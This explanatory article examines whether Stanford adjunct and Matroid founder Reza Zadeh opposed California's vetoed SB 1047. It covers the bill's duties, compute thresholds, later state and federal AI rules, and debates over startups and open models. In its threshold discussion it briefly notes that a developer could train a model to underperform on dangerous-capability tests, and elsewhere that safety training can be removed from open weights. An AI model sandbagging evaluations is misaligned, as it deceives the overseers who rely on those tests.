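# Reza Zadeh on California's SB 1047 and AI regulation

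## Reza Zadeh, SB 1047 and the public record

Reza Zadeh is a computer scientist, the founder and chief executive of the computer-vision company Matroid, and an adjunct professor at Stanford University. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

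No known first-hand statement supports the description of Zadeh as a critic of the bill. Matroid's accounts of his public appearances don't mention SB 1047. Neither Zadeh nor Matroid is listed among the signatories of the September 2024 *Open Letter* in which researchers and founders asked Newsom to veto the bill. Zadeh may well have opposed it anyway, and a dated post on his X account, Reza_Zadeh, could settle the question.

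### Zadeh's work

Much of Zadeh's early work was on open-source software. He co-authored MLlib, the machine-learning library of Apache Spark. Spark splits large computations across a cluster of machines, and MLlib provides standard learning algorithms that can run this way. He was also on the founding team of Databricks, the company that commercializes Spark. According to a speaker biography from ADIPEC, a large energy conference, he began working on AI in 2005, on a research team at Google.

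This history doesn't establish Zadeh's view on open models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People who build or use such models were among the bill's loudest opponents, but MLlib is a toolkit that contains no large trained model. Someone could be glad to have given it away and still want safety tests before a company released the weights of a very powerful system. A researcher's standing in the field doesn't predict much here either. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported SB 1047, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it.

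Zadeh founded Matroid in 2016. Its customers can train models called "detectors" without writing code. Each detector picks out a chosen object, defect or event in images and video. According to Matroid's *About Our Computer Vision Company*, governments and companies use the product to find objects, defects and lapses in safety compliance. Matroid also says there that it aims to "accelerate AI, responsibly", a goal that both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could have endorsed.

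Matroid had raised $33.5 million in total by late 2020, and SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if training it cost more than $100 million. On those figures, the bill would not have regulated Matroid directly. The company might have had an indirect interest in whether large developers kept releasing models for smaller companies to adapt. It might equally have had an interest in more regulation, since it sells software for monitoring compliance. Both are guesses about the company's interests and are not evidence of what its chief executive thought.

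### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent what the text termed critical harms. These included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone to make or use;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- death, injury or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

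The last category covered other threats to public safety of comparable severity. The definition did not include faked images, biased hiring software or lost jobs.

SB 1047's duties applied to developers of covered models, those whose training exceeded thresholds for both compute and cost. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The main compute threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Lower thresholds applied to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to change or specialize its behavior.

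Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and limit their risk. It would have had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state attorney general. It would also have had to protect the model against theft and misuse. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, singled out one part of that duty, guarding against "unsafe post-training modifications", as important for open models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can attempt such modifications.

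The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, halting both training and running copies. The final text limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control, so a company did not have to recall weights that others had already downloaded, which it could not have done.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

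"Reasonable care" comes from ordinary negligence law, where a court asks after the fact what a sensible person in the same position would have done. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the term in a comment under the *Open Letter*. Chilson expected companies to guess what courts would accept and then copy one another, because a new approach to safety would carry more legal risk than a common one. That is a fair worry in a field with few settled practices, but developers already have to make much the same guess under negligence law, so the bill would mostly have worsened an existing problem.

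The developer also had duties after release. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The attorney general could sue, and if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

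### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Eight days later, the law firm Benesch published an alert, *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), whose headline called the shutdown duty a "kill switch". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that backed the bill, testified on it on 23 April and 2 July, according to *Sunny Gandhi*, an entry in a CalMatters database of California politics. In between, on 6 May, the bill went onto the appropriations suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money, as LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows. The bill came off the list, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

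The industry was harder to persuade. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes Wiener facing a skeptical crowd at the headquarters of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The bill then required developers to test very large models and certify that the models were unlikely to cause major harms.

In August the Assembly's appropriations committee substantially amended the bill. It removed provisions that would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and exposed developers to perjury charges for false certifications. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Both houses had approved the amended bill by the end of the month. Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that it sorted models by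 size and cost instead of by how people used them.

The date of any criticism of SB 1047 matters because the legislature amended the bill. A complaint from June about perjury or the new agency concerns provisions that the legislature later removed, while the *Open Letter*, from September, concerns the final text. If a statement by Zadeh surfaces, its date will show which version of the bill he meant.

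Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported in July that the bill would make large developers publish their safety protocols and report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of sensitive technical details. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists several concessions to critics, including a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, which SB 53 would regulate, supported the bill. Newsom signed it that September.

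### Zadeh's public statements, 2024 to 2026

While California debated these bills, Zadeh spoke in public repeatedly, mostly about the environment. The occasion that came closest to AI regulation was a meeting with Pope Francis at the Vatican in June 2024, when SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Matroid attended as a member of the Sustainable Markets Initiative, a business network that King Charles III founded. The day before, the Pope had addressed G7 leaders on AI. Zeller (2024) writes in *Matroid at G7 Summit Sidelines with His Holiness Pope Francis*, an account for Matroid's website, that in the speech the Pope called for shared principles for using AI and an outright ban on some applications, and said that no machine should ever take a human life.

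Zadeh's own remarks, as Zeller reports them, were about what AI can do for sustainability. It can help optimize aviation fuels and the production of aerospace materials. It can also track satellites, predict collisions in crowded orbits, and measure methane emissions and deforestation from space. Zeller adds that such data helps governments carry out environmental policies and judge whether they work, which makes AI a tool of regulation. Zeller reports no remarks by Zadeh on whether AI itself needs regulating.

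In October 2024, a month after the veto, Zadeh met King Charles at the Commonwealth summit in Samoa. Zeller's post about it, *Matroid at CHOGM 2024* (2024), contains one of the few direct quotations from Zadeh: "AI can serve as a bridge between what we observe and how we act". The next month he attended a gathering of energy and technology executives, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in the United Arab Emirates. He spoke there of "leveraging technology for meaningful environmental impact", according to Zeller's *ENACT Majlis 2024* (2024). The ADIPEC programme lists him as presenting case studies on visual monitoring in the energy industry.

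The pattern continued in March 2025. Zeller's *SMI, Terra Carta, and Astra Carta* (2025) recounts that at Hampton Court Palace Zadeh discussed energy use with Bernard Looney, the former chief executive of BP, and satellite traffic with the astronaut Tim Peake. Zeller's report of the 2026 summit, *Terra Carta 2026* (2026), is about companies using AI in factories and infrastructure. It mentions regulation only to say that Matroid's customers can monitor their compliance with it, and it does not quote Zadeh.

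One sentence in these posts, a promotional one by Zeller, touches on who should govern AI. The June and October 2024 accounts both end with a notice that Zadeh will speak at future events about how "AI stewardship by ethical leaders like Matroid is critical to AI success". A supporter of SB 1047 could have written this, since the bill relied on developers to write and follow their own safety protocols. It could also be read as a preference for voluntary responsibility over law, and Matroid has signed the Astra Carta, a set of voluntary commitments on the sustainable use of space.

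These accounts contain no statement by Zadeh on SB 1047, SB 53, federal orders, the EU's AI Act, open models, calls for a pause in AI development, or preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. This is weak evidence of indifference, because a chief executive is unlikely to take sides on a contested state bill in company publicity about a royal summit.

### The veto letter and Zadeh's colleagues

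The better indirect evidence for Zadeh's opposition is his ties to two people named on the *Open Letter*. The first and third names are Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, two of the co-founders of Databricks. Matroid lists an "Ion" and a "Matei" among its board and advisers, and their job titles at Databricks leave little doubt that they are Stoica and Zaharia. Zadeh has also served on Databricks' technical advisory board. The letter warned that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI and discourage small businesses, and Zadeh has worked in both open-source AI and small business.

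Still, Stoica and Zaharia signed as Berkeley professors, so their signatures do not commit Databricks, let alone the head of another company they advise. If anything, the connection makes Zadeh's absence slightly more interesting, because he could easily have heard about the letter from two of its first three signatories.

Zadeh's absence from the list is also weak evidence of his views. The list has 228 entries, with a few people appearing twice, and dates from 16 September 2024, 13 days before the veto (the letter gives the year as 2023, evidently by mistake). The organizers were still adding names at that point. People signed by filling in a web form, and someone who fully agreed with the letter might never have got round to it. There were also other letters, including one from Y Combinator founders in 2024 and several about open-source AI in 2023, and absence from the September list is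 no evidence about whether he signed those.

Even a signature on the letter would not have shown Zadeh's reasons, because the comments under it give several, and a person could hold one without the others. Eric Auld of Together AI, a company that hosts open models, was "not dogmatic" but thought the bill premature because nobody yet knew the right safety standards. Scott Brennan, a publisher, wanted less regulation in California generally. Others alleged regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped by or for established firms to protect them from competitors.

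Stoica has apparently continued to argue about AI rules. A May 2026 commentary in Fortune (2026) that seems to be his criticizes the Trump administration for considering tests and approval of AI models before their release, an approach he thinks "focuses on the wrong target". The commentary concerns a federal proposal made about 20 months after the SB 1047 veto and is evidence of Stoica's views, not Zadeh's.

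## Compute thresholds and the choice between state, federal and international rules

To fall under SB 1047, a newly trained model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Under the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer only had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, based on average cloud prices at the start of training.

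Fine-tuned models had a separate test. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A copy with less fine-tuning was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had duties toward it. But the definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, but an awkward one, because the bill required developers to test for the effects of later modifications.

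From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, attributes this power to the Frontier Model Division, which the August amendments had removed.) If the agency had missed its deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation, so a model that cost $60 million to train would have been outside the bill even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to a tenth of its original level.

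### A worked example

A common approximation is that training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

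Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which are the figures for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but well under half of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

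The cost of 10^26 operations depends on the chips and their price. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that speed, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the whole run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million. At $3 it would cost about $208 million. At $1.40 it would cost about $97 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

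Cheaper computing would therefore have raised the real threshold. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the compute test determines which models are covered. At $1 an hour, it buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so the cost test determines coverage.

Wiener stressed that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The $10 million figure made the bill sound broader than it was, because reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million on the assumptions above.

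### Size as a stand-in for danger

The case for a compute threshold is indirect. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* favors thresholds on balance but gives examples that don't fit this pattern. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, normally looks for molecules with low toxicity. When researchers reversed that goal, it proposed tens of thousands of poisons in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed very little compute compared with a large language model. A threshold low enough to catch such tools would also catch many harmless ones.

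Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. The article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, matching a September 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25 operations by December 2026, an eighth as many.

Fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools can improve a model after its main training run as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. With a fivefold gain, a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained on 10^26. Counting the compute these methods use wouldn't fix this, because they use so little. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, also point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and gets much of the original's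 ability with a fraction of the compute. They think it highly likely that efficient models will make the existing thresholds obsolete.

That conclusion is too strong for the largest developers, which have tended to use efficiency gains to build better models. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A fixed threshold still catches those models, but it misses models that later reach the same abilities with less compute. A threshold therefore points regulators at the right companies if the worry is a new and untested ability, but if the worry is that a known dangerous ability will eventually spread to many people, it will fail at about the time that happens.

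Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also fear that developers will stop training just below the threshold and release worse models. A leading developer that did this would lose capability and probably customers. A company some way behind seems more likely to do it.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that the alternatives are harder to use. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. Regulators can check the figure afterwards against cloud providers' billing records. Tests of dangerous abilities measure something closer to the risk, but they can only be run after the developer has paid for training, and no standard method exists. They also can't prove that an ability is absent, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. A high compute threshold also spares nearly all small developers from testing. These reasons support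 using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but they don't justify treating every model below the threshold as safe.

### The veto and the startups

Many startups feared that SB 1047 would affect them, directly or through the models they built on. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, raised nearly the opposite concern, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Addressing that concern would have meant regulating more companies, including some that had asked for the veto.

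His second objection, which was closer to theirs, was that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A rule based on use would address this objection. Colorado passed one in 2024 for AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. But such a rule does little about the harms SB 1047 addressed, because someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a weapon isn't using it in a regulated setting.

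Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10^26 operations and applies regardless of how people use the model. It therefore seems unlikely that the threshold alone led to the veto. The bills differ more in the duties they impose: SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report safety information, while SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases.

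### Where other laws draw the line

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 federal order | 10^26 (10^23 for mainly biological data) | None | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators can add models below the threshold | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
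| June 2026 federal order | None | Classified test of cyber abilities | Voluntary |

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models above its threshold. President Trump revoked it on returning to office.

The EU set a lower threshold, which covered models already in use, such as GPT-4. California's was about five times GPT-4's training compute and was aimed at the next generation. The European threshold is also less rigid. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold if they have comparable abilities, which at least partly addresses Newsom's worry about small models. The Commission can change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in March 2026. The Act as adopted allowed it to fine developers of these models from August 2026.

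AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows how California changed its approach. SB 53 has no cost test, so it will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Developers' duties depend on their revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's large model does not become a "frontier developer" unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

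The revenue test protects small companies better than SB 1047's cost test did, but a new company with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue could train one of the most powerful models in the world and face only the lighter duties.

SB 53 also gives state agencies less power to adjust its definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" and acknowledged that some powerful models might escape it. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also covers models distilled from a covered model, in an attempt to close one such gap. It takes effect in January 2027.

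No international agreement sets binding rules based on a compute threshold. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but it is voluntary and has no such threshold.

### Congress or the states

Some critics of SB 1047 argued that national security was not California's business. Newsom rejected this in his veto message, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Wiener replied that he would support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and the state had a responsibility to lead until Congress acted.

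The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that they are unconstitutional. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, calls this argument meritless for the best-known state laws. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a state law is generally safe from such a challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, which these AI laws don't do. An older test lets courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks a judge is unlikely to do that here, because it would mean overruling a legislature's view of what makes people safer.

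Congress could still reasonably prefer one national standard to state rules, and it has the power to impose one. Both California bills allowed for federal rules. SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a comparable federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own.

In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters tried to put into that summer's budget bill. Under the final drafts, states that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have risked their other broadband grants if they regulated AI. The attempt failed, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) presents SB 53 as a possible template for other states in the absence of federal standards.

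The administration then tried to act without Congress. A draft executive order leaked in November 2025, and Trump signed an order against state AI rules in December. Bullock points out that a president generally can't override state law by executive order, and the draft did not claim to. The draft told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband funds from states whose AI laws it disliked. Bullock thought the funding threat was the part most likely to work, whether or not it was legal, because some states might drop their bills to avoid years in court. California could do without the money more easily than most states.

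A bipartisan attempt followed in Congress. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had fought every federal preemption effort since the previous December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

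Wiener's prediction has been correct so far. More than two years after the veto, Congress has not set a standard for the largest models or stopped the states from setting their own.

### Voluntary federal rules

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is much weaker than the federal approval of models that Stoica seems to have criticized in Fortune. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

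The order also drops compute as the dividing line. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, federal agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". Testing abilities answers the objection that compute thresholds measure size instead of danger, at least for cyberattacks. But because the test is classified, outsiders can't check where the line is or whether it makes sense. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* reported that the White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it.

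On 29 September 2026, exactly two years after the SB 1047 veto, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The commitments are all voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

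That may understate the accord's significance. Outside audits were also part of SB 1047, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

Until those commitments become law, a company can abandon them without breaking any rule. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act now without binding replacements, the largest American developers would still have duties under the EU's AI Act, but most of their commitments in the United States would be voluntary.

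## Startups, open models and the charge of regulatory capture

Opponents argued that SB 1047 would burden startups, stop companies from releasing open models and protect the largest developers from competition. Many of these arguments concern clauses that the legislature later removed, several of them in the version of 19 August 2024. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August of that year.

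### Startups

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), made a detailed case about startups in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, when the bill's 3 July version was current. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. The letter replied to Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), which argued that startups had nothing to fear because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

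The firm answered that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend that much on training, and that several of its own companies had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted only the computing used to train a model, priced at average cloud rates, so the amount a company has raised is a poor guide to whether its models would be covered. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a16z partner Midha (2024) had complained that nobody knew whether data and researchers' salaries counted, and the bill's definition settles much of that complaint. Some startups do train models on this scale, and SB 1047 would have regulated them. That seems right, since being made by a new company doesn't make a model safer.

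The trade group NetChoice (2024) and seven other organizations raised a narrower problem when they asked Newsom to veto the amended bill. They argued that the average price of cloud computing is hard to determine because customers negotiate private discounts. This would have mattered to few companies other than those close to the bill's $100 million threshold.

In its letter, a16z identified a real gap in Wiener's account of the fine-tuning rules. The July version of the bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost, and the August amendments added the $10 million minimum. But a16z then counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. Those figures were for training whole models, while the clause counted only the computing used to fine-tune a model already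 over the main threshold. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached that threshold.

The letter's broadest claim was that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This claim rested on the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included copies with very small changes. But the bill put its safety duties on developers, and the final text defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one beyond the thresholds. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* is correct that a company spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations.

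The July version of SB 1047 required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator warned that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly lying. a16z largely accepted this, but worried that company officers would have to swear to guesses and that lawyers would pad the certificates with every risk they could think of. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

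Matroid is a useful example of how far an ordinary startup was from the thresholds. Its reported funding, $33.5 million as of October 2020, would buy about 2.4 × 10^25 operations at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. If Matroid had spent every dollar of that on computing, it would have reached about a quarter of the main threshold and fallen short of the fine-tuning threshold too. Later funding or revenue would raise the figure, but a company that sells visual inspection software has little reason to spend $100 million training one model. (This is an analysis of the bill, not an argument that Zadeh is known to have made.)

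Any effect on Matroid would probably have come through other companies' models. Matroid sells a version of its software that runs offline at a customer's site. Offline software can include an open model but can't call a closed one over the internet. If large developers had stopped releasing weights, a company selling such software would have had to train its own models or use older ones.

Opponents also argued that the bill would hurt startups indirectly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described a fear that companies like Meta would close off their models, leaving nothing for startups that could not afford to build their own. The AI Alliance, an industry group, also warned that startups would lose access to advanced models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, answered that most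 startups would feel no impact because the bill applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Gandhi was right about the bill's direct duties, but startups could still have lost access to the models they relied on.

### The shutdown duty

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't delete or switch off their copies, or see how they use them. Brooks (2024) pointed out in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month. A duty to shut down every copy would have effectively banned the open release of covered models.

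An early draft left room for that reading because it defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all copies on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person", without making clear that the person had to be the developer. Scott Alexander quotes the definition in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* and reports that Wiener's office meant the narrower version, which excluded other people's copies.

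In July Wiener told a16z that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The firm noticed that the new wording set this limit for derivatives but not for the covered model itself. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied the limit to both.

The shutdown duty in the final bill therefore did not ban open release, and it is doubtful that the earlier versions did. The a16z letter also argued that a "kill switch" would give hackers a way in, like a backdoor in encryption. But the bill did not tell developers how to shut a model down, and a company can stop a model on its own servers without building anything into the weights.

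### Liability for modified copies

Brooks, head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, made a stronger argument on 23 August about the amended bill. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and to make sure that people could trace their actions back to the model. Brooks thought developers could not do this for copies that other people held, and compared the requirement to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

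The original developer stayed responsible for a copy of its model unless someone fine-tuned that copy past both thresholds. The drafting mistake described earlier left cheap fine-tunes out of the definition of a derivative. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a long defense of the bill, Zvi still reads the definition as including them, and opponents read it that way too.

Removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but Alexander notes that anyone with the weights could easily undo that training. The original developer would still have been responsible for the modified copy, so before releasing the weights it would have had to consider what the model could do without its safeguards.

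SB 1047 would not have required developers to guarantee that their models were harmless. Midha claimed in June that developers had to prove their models could not possibly be used for any of the listed hazards. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, calls this untrue, because the bill then asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made a complaint similar to Midha's about a "limited duty exemption", which a California State Assembly committee later proposed to delete. In late August, Brooks still wrote that the bill required a guarantee, although the standard was by then reasonable care. Brooks also suggested that ordinary fraud could count toward the $500 million in damage, but the bill specified damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and from crimes by models acting with little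 human oversight.

The final text also excluded liability for harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and for harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. Wiener argued that developers already faced broader liability, since anyone harmed by a model can sue for negligence. a16z replied in its letter that software contracts often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That reply is weak for the harms at issue here, because the victims of a biological weapon would have lost more than money, and most would never have signed a contract with the developer.

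Still, SB 1047 would have added to the legal risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. If a violation caused harm, the penalty on a model with $100 million of training compute could have reached $10 million for a first violation, on top of damages. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users. Startups would not have had to accept liability in exchange for access to a model, but developers would have lost one of their usual ways of managing risk. A company that gives away its model's weights may not have revenue to offset that risk, as a company that sells access does.

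The bill would probably have deterred some open releases. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Meta made this argument to Wiener in June. The number of releases affected would have depended on what the models could do. If tests without safeguards showed no serious danger, a developer could have shown reasonable care fairly easily. If they showed that a model could really help someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties, releasing the weights would probably have been illegal, and preventing that release was the purpose of the bill. Alexander accepts that such a rule might eventually end the open release of the most advanced models, and thinks that sounds good. The bill would have hurt open AI most when the tests were inconclusive, because a cautious legal department would often have blocked the release.

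### Regulatory capture

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng described how regulatory capture might work. Compliance requires lawyers, auditors and reports, which a team without revenue can't afford, and a regulator that can change the rules gives large companies a reason to lobby it. The version of the bill he discussed still included the Frontier Model Division, whose five-person board could charge fees, set standards and change the fine-tuning threshold. He feared that companies hostile to open source would lobby the board to raise the cost of compliance until open-source contributors dropped out. Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" for much the same reason.

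Some compliance costs are fixed, so they weigh more on smaller developers. Because SB 1047 exempted the smallest, the disadvantage would have fallen on challengers just large enough to be covered. Alexander guessed that safety testing under an early draft of the bill would add less than 1% to the cost of a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but he left out lawyers and audits. If the full cost were $5 million, a company training one $100 million model would pay 5% of its training budget, a company spending $1 billion would pay 0.5%, and a startup training small models would pay nothing.

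The August amendments dealt with much of the rest of Ng's argument. They removed the Frontier Model Division, and the final text contains no power to charge developers fees. A nine-member board remained and had to approve the Government Operations Agency's audit rules and compute thresholds. One seat was for the AI industry and another for the open-source community, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Lobbyists would still have had decisions to try to influence, particularly on the audit rules, which were binding. But neither the board nor the agency could lower the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so they could not have brought small teams under the law as Ng feared.

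The Markup reported that Anthropic, a large developer, had asked for the division's removal as one of several conditions for supporting the bill, and Zvi credits the company with many of the final amendments. A company that SB 1047 would have regulated therefore helped to shape it, which is part of what people mean by capture. But the changes it obtained weakened the regulator and lightened the duties of its rivals as well as its own.

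OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest developers, opposed the bill, which is strong evidence that they were not behind it. Elon Musk's xAI, a newer competitor, supported it, which is the reverse of what the capture theory would predict. In a post written after the veto, Astral Codex Ten argues that the three companies' opposition proved the theory "exactly wrong". That goes too far, because a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule hurts its competitors more, and an industry can come to dominate a regulator that it once tried to block.

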